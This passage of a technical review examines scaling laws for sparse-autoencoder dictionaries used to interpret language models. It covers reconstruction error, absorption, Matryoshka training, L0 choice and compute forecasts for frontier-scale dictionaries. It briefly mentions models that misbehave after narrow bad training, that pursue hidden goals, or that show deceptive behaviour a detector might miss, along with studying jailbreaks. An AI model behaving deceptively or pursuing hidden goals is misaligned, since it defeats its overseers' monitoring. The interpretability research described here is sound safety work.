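| Cross-layer, JumpReLU | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300,000 to 30 million in total | — | — | — | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Cross-layer, TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 8,192 to 32,768 per layer | 360 active in total | — | 0.16 | Zhuo and colleagues |

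## Does lower reconstruction error make a dictionary more useful?

The scaling laws predict reconstruction error, but people train dictionaries to get latents that represent something and help explain what the subject model does. Gao and colleagues tested for such latents with several other measures, and later benchmarks added more. Most of these measures improve as the dictionary grows, but some get worse. The number of active latents often affects them differently than it affects reconstruction error.

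### Damage to the subject model's predictions

Downstream loss follows reconstruction error more closely than the other measures do. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the dictionary size, the rise in downstream loss followed a clean power law in reconstruction error. Researchers can therefore use a forecast of a larger dictionary's reconstruction error to predict how much the subject model's loss will rise.

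However, each architecture needs its own conversion curve, because TopK increases downstream loss less than ReLU does at the same reconstruction error. Raising $k$ far above its trained value also broke the relation between error and loss, worsening reconstruction much more than downstream loss.

When the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of its loss, on a scale where 0% means a residual stream set to zero and 100% means the intact model. That small shortfall still raised the loss to that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

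OpenAI did not publish the losses behind these figures, but a made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, and zeroing the residual stream raises it to 12.00. If the loss is 2.18 with the dictionary in place, the dictionary recovers 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. But loss falls slowly with pretraining compute. If it takes ten times the compute to lower the loss from 2.18 to 2.00, the model with the dictionary in place has the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

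If a worse dictionary raised the loss twice as much, to 2.36, it would still recover 96.4%, less than two percentage points lower. On the same compute curve, however, it would match a model trained with about 1% of the compute instead of 10%. The compute comparison is more informative because it compares the degraded model with working language models. It is still limited, because two models with the same average loss can differ in what they do well.

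### Probes, explanations and ablations

Gao and colleagues tested autoencoders for GPT-2 small on 61 classification tasks, using the best single latent for each task. Scores generally improved with more total latents. With more active latents, they improved at first and then got worse. Larger dictionaries have an advantage in this test because the best of 100,000 latents is more likely to fit a task by accident than the best of 2,000.

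To measure explainability, the team used a program that describes each latent with short token patterns, some with wildcards. A good description covers most of the text that activates the latent (recall) and little other text (precision). One latent's description had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Dictionaries with many total latents and few active ones were the easiest to describe. A dictionary that splits a broad concept into latents for single words may score better just because the program can express only simple patterns.

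In a stricter test, the team calculated each latent's activation from its description, decoded the results and gave them to GPT-2 small in place of the real activations. Larger and sparser dictionaries again did less damage to the model's predictions.

The last measure concerns a latent's effects. Switching off one latent changes the scores that the subject model gives to possible next tokens. If $v$ lists the changes for every vocabulary token at 16 positions, with $N$ entries in total, the measure is

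$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}\right)^2.$$

If $m$ entries change by the same amount and the rest stay at zero, this equals $m/N$, so it estimates the share of scores that a latent affects. Latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries had values of 10 to 14%. Single dimensions of the residual stream had a value of 60%, close to the 64% expected for random numbers. The effects generally became more concentrated as the total number of latents or the number of active latents increased, but the trend for active latents reversed at $k=512$.

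So no single $k$ is best on all these measures. A small $k$ is best for token-pattern explanations, while a larger $k$, still well below the activation dimension, is best for probes and ablations.

### Which scores fall as dictionaries widen

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 dictionaries of seven architectures on eight measures. Its main comparison across sizes used dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka architecture in the table trains several nested dictionaries at once.

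| Measure | More latents, most architectures | More latents, Matryoshka | L0 that tends to score best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | better | high |
| Written descriptions predict activity | better | better | low |
| Absorption | worse | slightly worse | high |
| Removing an unwanted concept | worse | generally better | moderate |
| Classification with a few latents | little clear difference | little clear difference | moderate |

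The improvement in written descriptions may be partly an artefact of the test, which only requires a description to distinguish passages that activate the latent from random ones. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" is too broad, but it would pass because few random passages contain the word. The problem grows with dictionary size because latents become more specific.

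The test for removing an unwanted concept starts with a classifier that should recognise a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender. Karvonen and colleagues switched off the latents most closely associated with gender and measured how much the classifier improved. In most architectures, wider dictionaries did worse. This may be because feature splitting spreads gender over more latents, so that switching off 20 of them leaves more of it behind. But the decline persisted when they varied the number of latents they switched off.

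In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the removal score on artificial activations whose true features he knew and found it unreliable. When he removed 10 latents, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. When he removed 50 or more, dictionaries closer to the true features tended to score lower. The score's decline with width is therefore weak evidence that wider dictionaries separate concepts less well. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, which he regards as a test for one specific failure.

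All the dictionaries were trained on the same number of tokens, which could also affect the trends because wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge. Under the rule for GPT-4, a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs about six times as many tokens, so the widest ones were probably furthest from convergence when training stopped. More data may not fix absorption, though, since absorption became more common in the Llama experiments as the number of distinct activations grew.

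### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a second latent that responds to variants of "short" is active instead.

The second latent also carries information about the first letter. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off made the model much less likely to answer "S", but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it.

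Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. In a toy example from the same paper, a general concept appears in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If each concept has its own latent, an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. If the specific latent carries both concepts' directions and the general latent stays off whenever the specific one is active, the average falls to 0.25 and the reconstruction remains perfect. A TopK dictionary can then activate another latent instead and lower its error.

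A wider dictionary has room for more word-specific latents, and each can stop a general latent from firing on its word. If the most common words get their own latents first, the general latent will fail where it would have been active most often. Chanin and colleagues found this problem, called absorption, in every language-model dictionary they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. A latent for deceptive behaviour could also miss some cases without warning, however low the dictionary's reconstruction error.

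### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to make absorption costly. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-offs $m$. The first $m$ latents must then reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2 .$$

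Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs. The largest cut-off includes the full dictionary. The method also uses the extra loss term for dead latents.

One of their examples comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" because a new latent responded to that name instead.

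Nesting can penalize absorption. Suppose that "female" and "Lily" have perpendicular directions of strength 1, and that the smaller of two nested dictionaries contains only the "female" latent. With absorption, that latent is off on "Lily", so the small dictionary has a squared error of 2 and the full one has an error of 0. Without absorption, the errors are 1 and 0. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss each time the name occurs. This penalty disappears if both latents are in the smallest nested dictionary.

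In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of the eight measures at the usual L0 of 40 to 200. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than the others, and their advantage in removing an unwanted concept was absent on the much smaller Pythia-160M. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents in every training run or at every sparsity level.

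Matryoshka dictionaries have somewhat higher reconstruction error, though Bussmann and colleagues consider the increase minor. At the slope of 0.09 that the GPT-4 law gives for $k=32$, 5% more error is equivalent on the scaling curve to 42% fewer latents. Someone who chose architectures by their error curves would therefore reject Matryoshka dictionaries, even for purposes they would serve better.

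### A wrong L0 mixes concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a right value, and that setting it lower produces wrong latents. Papers often plot error against L0 and treat L0 instead as a free choice between accuracy and simplicity.

Suppose a dictionary can activate only one latent per token and uses its "France" latent on tokens about France, half of which are also about wine. The "France" and "wine" directions are perpendicular, and each has strength 1. A pure "France" latent leaves an error of 0 on the tokens about France alone and 1 on those also about wine, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the latent's direction 32 degrees towards "wine" reduces the average to 0.19. Training therefore favours the tilted latent, even though it adds some "wine" to the reconstruction of every token about France, including those that aren't about wine.

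The paper shows the same effect in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary was not a local minimum of the error, so training that started there moved away from it. The trained dictionary also mixed concepts that rarely occur together, with a negative sign.

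Too high an L0 also led to mixed latents, but many of the others remained correct. The dictionary still learned the right features when L0 started too high and came down to 11 during training, but when L0 started too low, many latents stayed wrong even after it was corrected. This is a point in favour of schedules like Anthropic's, which start with thousands of active latents.

The joint law for GPT-4 cannot be used to find the right $k$, because its predicted error falls smoothly as $k$ rises, with no distinct change at the number of concepts on a typical token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that mix the same concepts point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

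For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classification with a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The method is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding an exact optimum, because some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

Other tests point to lower values. Chanin and colleagues found that latents for first letters in Gemma 2 2B were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise across tasks. So we can't yet treat 200 as the correct L0, even for these small models. If 200 is roughly right, $k=32$ is probably far too low for GPT-4, and some of the fall in error along that curve would come from better mixtures of concepts.

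A practical approach is to choose $k$ using probes and checks for mixing, then use the scaling law to estimate how the error changes with $n$ at that $k$.

### How far to trust the error

Training loss is a reasonable proxy for a dictionary's quality when runs differ only in learning rate or training length, because a lower loss then mostly reflects better-trained directions. OpenAI's probe scores on GPT-4 support this use, since they kept improving during training. Anthropic's researchers had reservations about using training loss as a proxy for quality.

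The available alternatives to reconstruction error are also much noisier. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three random starts each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each random start. Someone tuning a training recipe on such scores could easily pick a variant that did well by chance.

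Even when reconstruction error is measured precisely, the dictionary with the lowest error may not be the most useful. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. One design used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered them best, although they explained comparatively little variance.

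When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, with more overlap, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance, but its latents matched the true features less well. This happened because it used accidental overlaps between directions. Curved concepts cannot be the cause of this result, since every feature in the test is a straight line.

Even the best dictionaries were only moderately successful detectors. Their latents reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activations with labels reached 0.97. Chanin, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that classifiers built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on real language models.

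*SynthSAEBench* used a single dictionary size, so it does not show that reconstruction error becomes a worse guide to usefulness as dictionaries grow. The main reason to think it does is absorption, which lowers the error at a given L0 and becomes more common with width. Extra latents also bring real gains, since about 40% of those tested at each stage of the GPT-2 stitching experiments pointed in new directions. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in error comes from absorption and how much from new directions, and no published scaling law separates the two.

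## What do the laws predict for frontier models?

A dictionary with a latent for most of the concepts in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) might need a billion latents or more. The joint law for GPT-4 was fitted to dictionaries of at most about a hundred thousand latents, and the largest published dictionary seems to be the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million. Any forecast for a billion latents therefore extrapolates far beyond the data. The assumed number of training tokens alone can change the estimated compute by a factor of seven.

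### The largest dictionaries so far

OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 is the best documented of the large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, or about 305,000 updates at their usual batch size. They split the dictionary into 512 parts, and on every token the processors had to compare their highest scores to find the top $k$ overall. The extra loss term for dead latents added about 10% to the compute. Only 7% of latents were dead at the end, so about 15.6 million were alive, a third more than in the Sonnet dictionary, which has twice as many latents in total.

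The run also had weaknesses that the error curves don't show. The text came in passages of 64 tokens, which may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A large fraction of randomly chosen text examples that activated a latent did not fit a single clear meaning, especially for GPT-4. The team thought that better techniques, more latents and more training tokens could fix this.

OpenAI used a smaller dictionary a year later in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studied why training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others. The dictionary has 2.1 million latents, an eighth as many as the GPT-4 one, with $k=64$. The researchers trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and then applied it to fine-tuned versions, which avoids training a new dictionary for each one.

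Other developers have spread their latents over many layers. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports more than 30 million latents in over 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, an average of about 75,000 each. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 1 million latents, but only at four layers. *Qwen-Scope* describes dictionaries of about 80,000 latents at each of the 64 layers of its 27-billion-parameter model, or 5.2 million latents in total for each value of $k$.

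| Subject model | Latents in the largest dictionary | Layers with a dictionary of this size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | one | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million in total | one cross-layer transcoder for all layers | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | one | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 million | one | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* |
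| Gemma 3 27B | 1 million | four | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 128,000 | all 40 | *Qwen-Scope* |

Dictionaries also exist for much larger open models. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, announced two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The company later collected 3 billion activations overnight from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its *interpretability infra at frontier scale*. If the GPT-4 rule for convergence applied to that model, 3 billion tokens would be enough for a dictionary of roughly 15,000 to 120,000 latents.

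Of these developers, only Google has published a clear figure for compute. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope collection took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. The paper puts the figure at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the dictionaries took more than $6\times10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI gave no absolute figure for the GPT-4 run. Anthropic withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some of its plots, partly for competitive reasons.

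### A billion latents

The frequency threshold measured on Sonnet implies that a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A dictionary with a billion latents would be about 60 times the size of the GPT-4 dictionary. If the tokens needed grow with the number of latents $n$ as $n^{0.65}$, as they did in the smaller GPT-4 runs, the larger dictionary needs about 14 times as many tokens ($60^{0.65}$) and about 850 times the compute.

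This assumes that 40 billion tokens were enough for 16 million latents, but that run stopped before it converged. We can start instead from the 65,536-latent dictionary, which took between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate. Another rule, from Templeton and colleagues, is that tokens grow in proportion to the number of latents.

| Assumption about tokens | Tokens for a billion latents | Compute, relative to the GPT-4 run |
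|---|---|---|
| $n^{0.65}$, from the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run | 570 billion | 850× |
| $n^{0.65}$, from 2.0 billion tokens at 65,536 latents | 1.0 trillion | 1,600× |
| In proportion to $n$, from the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run | 2.4 trillion | 3,600× |
| $n^{0.65}$, from 7.9 billion tokens at 65,536 latents | 4.1 trillion | 6,200× |

The lowest-compute case is probably too optimistic, because the dictionary would have to learn its rarest latents from about a quarter as many examples as in the GPT-4 run. In that run, a concept that occurs once in 16.8 million tokens came up about 2,400 times. With 570 billion tokens, a concept that occurs once in a billion would come up only 570 times.

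Extending the joint law to a billion latents, about 10,000 times as many as its largest dictionaries have, gives the following errors at convergence.

| Latents | Error at $k=32$ | Error at $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.336 |
| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.231 |
| 1 billion | 0.250 | 0.199 |

Increasing the number of latents sixtyfold, from 16.8 million to a billion, lowers the predicted error by about 15%. At a billion latents, the fitted floor accounts for about 80% of the remaining error at $k=32$ and 90% at $k=128$. If the only goal is lower error, it is better to keep 16.8 million latents and activate 128 of them, which gives a lower predicted error than a billion latents at $k=32$.

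The compute law leads to a similar conclusion. It predicts an error of $0.09+0.056=0.146$ for an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. The runs used to fit the law stop at about a hundred-thousandth of that compute, where the error is 0.237. According to the law, reaching an error of 0.10 would take about 800 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

That last number depends almost entirely on the floor. If the curve continued past the data as a straight line on logarithmic axes, the error at the full pretraining budget would be 0.13, fairly close to 0.146, but an error of 0.10 would take only about 160 times that budget. The forecast of roughly 0.15 is much less sensitive to the floor than any forecast for a larger budget.

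A billion latents could add more than these small reductions in error indicate. If the frequency rule holds, the dictionary would have latents for concepts about 60 times as rare, each of which contributes almost nothing to the average error.

### The cost of a dictionary against the cost of the model

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries for Sonnet were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They said this would be untenable and called for significantly more efficient algorithms. They had no estimate of how many features there are, and weren't sure that "all the features" is the right way to frame the problem.

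They did not publish a calculation, but a rough one shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose a model has $L$ layers and activations with $d$ dimensions. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues use, it has about $12Ld^2$ parameters, so training it on $D$ tokens takes about $72Ld^2D$ operations. With efficient software, training one dictionary of $n$ latents on $T$ tokens takes about $2ndT$. The cost of a dictionary at every layer, relative to the cost of the model, is therefore

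$$\frac{L\cdot 2ndT}{72\,L\,d^2D}=\frac{nT}{36\,dD}.$$

Training the dictionaries takes more compute than training the model if both use the same amount of text and each dictionary has more than 36 latents per activation dimension. Dictionaries for large models can have thousands of latents per dimension, and training them is practical only because it uses far less text.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, 83 layers and 10,000-dimensional activations, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training a dictionary on one layer, with the same size and training length as the GPT-4 one, would take 0.2% of the model's pretraining compute. Training one for each of the 83 layers would take about 19%. A dictionary with a billion latents would take between 1.9 and 14 times the pretraining compute for a single layer, depending on how many training tokens are assumed. For all layers, the range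 is about 160 to 1,150 times.

The same calculation can estimate how large a dictionary a given compute budget allows. In the case that needs 1.0 trillion tokens for a billion latents, 1% of the hypothetical model's pretraining compute is enough to train about 29 million latents to convergence at one layer. Ten percent is enough for about 120 million, and the full pretraining budget for about 470 million. Splitting the full budget across all the layers would allow about 32 million latents per layer, roughly the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary.

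Training a dictionary takes even more compute relative to pretraining when the model is a mixture of experts. If such a model uses a tenth of its weights on each token, its pretraining takes a tenth of the compute needed for a dense model of the same size, while a dictionary of a given size takes the same compute to train for either model.

Memory would be a problem too. A dictionary of a billion latents, each with a 10,000-dimensional encoder direction and decoder direction, would have 20 trillion weights, 200 times as many as the made-up model. If each part held as many latents as in the GPT-4 run, the dictionary would have to be split into about 30,000 parts.

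### Larger models, dead latents and more layers

The forecasts above use exponents from GPT-4, but the exponents would probably be worse for a larger subject model, as Gao and colleagues found within the GPT-4 family. At a width exponent of 0.163, halving the removable error takes 71 times as many latents and, with tokens growing as $n^{0.65}$, about 1,100 times the compute. If the exponent were 0.133, it would take about 180 times as many latents and more than 5,000 times the compute. Larger models also usually have wider activations, which increases the compute per latent.

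Dead latents widen the range further. Getting a billion alive latents could require anywhere from 1.1 billion in total, at OpenAI's dead rate, to 19 billion, on the Sonnet trend. The encoder would have to score all of them on every token. The low dead rate at 16 million latents is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the same countermeasures work at a billion.

However, multiplying the compute for one layer by the number of layers may overstate the compute needed to cover a whole model, because layers share concepts. When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer dictionaries into multi-layer ones, they got many latents that represented more or less the same concept at different layers. They avoided this by going through the layers in order and, for each latent they kept, excluding the most similar latents at later layers. They did not report how many distinct latents a full model would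 need, and they list matching latents across layers as an open problem.

The number of decoder matrices in a cross-layer transcoder, a type of multi-layer dictionary, grows with the square of the number of layers, and one for a model with 83 layers has 3,486. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive latents, which makes the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the weights still take up memory. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They also trained crosscoders, which reconstruct activations from several layers with a shared set of latents, on four selected layers of every Gemma 3 model.

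### Cheaper training

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed mixture-of-experts designs to reduce the compute that larger dictionaries need. In principle, if a billion latents are divided into about 32,000 groups, the router and the encoder together compute about 63,000 scores per token instead of a billion. For the made-up model, that is about 1.3 billion operations per token, compared with about 100 billion to run the model up to its middle layer.

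Producing the activations would then take the most compute. For 1.0 trillion tokens, this would take less than 2% of the pretraining compute, whereas an ordinary dictionary would take about 3.5 times the pretraining compute. This comparison assumes that the routed dictionary needs no more latents or tokens than the ordinary one, even though its groups would duplicate common concepts. All 20 trillion or more weights would still have to fit in memory. Tests of routed dictionaries have been far too small to show how much of this reduction in compute would hold in practice.

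Reusing activations could reduce how often the subject model has to run, but perhaps not by much at this size. On Llama-3.1 8B, a dictionary of 128,000 latents needed about 160 million distinct activations. If this number keeps growing in proportion to dictionary size, a billion latents would need about 1.2 trillion, which is more than the training tokens used in the two cases in the table that take the least compute.

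Storing the activations seems manageable. At 16-bit precision, 1.2 trillion activations from the hypothetical model would fill about 22 pebibytes, and Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes for the first Gemma Scope. But collecting the activations at Goodfire's rate of 3 billion a night would take about 400 nights without more or faster machines.

A method that learned rare concepts from fewer examples would help with all of this. Templeton and colleagues hoped that gradients, which measure how changing an activation would affect the model's output, could supply the missing information. Efficiency would have to improve by orders of magnitude. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Chris Olah, who helped found this field, called this not totally impossible but very uncertain.

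McDougall and colleagues found a more modest saving by starting multi-layer dictionaries from the weights of trained single-layer ones. They started the target L0 high and lowered it over 50,000 steps so that the joined dictionary could adjust gradually. The decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values, which suggests that much of the single-layer training carried over, though this method still requires compute to train the single-layer dictionaries first.

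### Accepting partial coverage

In his note, Olah considers whether most features will remain out of reach. He suggests that the vast majority of features could be exceptionally rare, including some that only help the model recite memorised text. Without a breakthrough, it may be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency, and researchers might have to study them indirectly. He adds that these features matter less because they are uncommon.

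We can use Zipf's law to roughly estimate how much a partial dictionary could cover. Suppose a model has a billion concepts whose frequencies follow this law, and each latent represents one concept. A dictionary with latents for the 12 million most common concepts would include only 1.2% of the concepts but cover 79% of all concept occurrences in text. That might be enough to explain what a model usually does.

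For safety work, a concept's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. A method for modifying a pathogen, for example, can be very rare in general text even though a developer badly wants to detect it. Coverage measured by occurrences would be almost the same whether or not the autoencoder had a feature for it.

### Training on a narrow domain

A dictionary for a single domain can capture rare concepts without being enormous. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby argue for this approach based on their medical dictionaries, and Muhamed and colleagues used it for physics. Goodfire's download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, offers one R1 dictionary for mathematics and one for general reasoning.

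Suppose a domain makes up 1% of all text, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears only there. Within the domain, the concept occurs once in 10 million tokens, so a dictionary trained only on that domain needs about 10 million alive latents for an even chance of having one for it. A general dictionary would need about a billion, which is 100 times as many latents and, if training tokens grow as $n^{0.65}$, about 2,000 times as much compute.

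Covering all text with a hundred such dictionaries would still take only about a twentieth of the compute of the general one. As with routing, this saves compute because each token trains only a small part of the latents, but here people choose the groups by topic instead of training a router. Like routing, it also duplicates common concepts, such as punctuation and grammar. It doesn't help with concepts that fall outside every chosen domain or that are very rare in all of them.

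### Transcoders and practical tasks

Transcoders can make an incomplete dictionary more useful for explaining a particular output, although they don't reduce the number of concepts in the model. McDougall and colleagues traced which latents influenced the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's prediction on one prompt. The cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than separate transcoders at each layer to account for the same share of the total influence, and adding a linear skip term reduced the number further. This agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' case for cross-layer transcoders, but a shorter explanation can still leave out whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

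McDougall and colleagues also write that they are now "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in using existing dictionaries to debug strange behaviour, explain jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and check whether a model pursues hidden goals. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise presented Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for studying jailbreaks and mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

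For such tasks, an alternative to a larger dictionary may be a probe, which is a classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen concept. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a good collection of dictionaries takes a lot of resources to build compared with probes. They ask researchers to compare dictionaries with simple baselines on real tasks and to measure how much the missing features matter in practice. A probe needs labelled examples, so it works only for concepts that someone has already thought of. A dictionary is most valuable for finding unexpected concepts, but those may well be among the rare ones it lacks.

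Leask and colleagues give a different reason to stop aiming for completeness. They concluded from their work on splitting and combined latents that there is no single correct set of latents. If so, no dictionary would be complete at any size, and the right size would depend on the task.

Templeton and colleagues still treat missing features as a serious limitation, but they don't expect a complete dictionary to be enough to understand a model. Attention has its own form of superposition, which a dictionary of the residual stream does not resolve, and the number of latents is also a challenge. Describing each of a billion latents from 2,000 tokens of examples would require a language model to read 2 trillion tokens. If that language model were the size of the made-up model, the reading would take about 7% of its pretraining compute. People would then need a way to search the billion descriptions.
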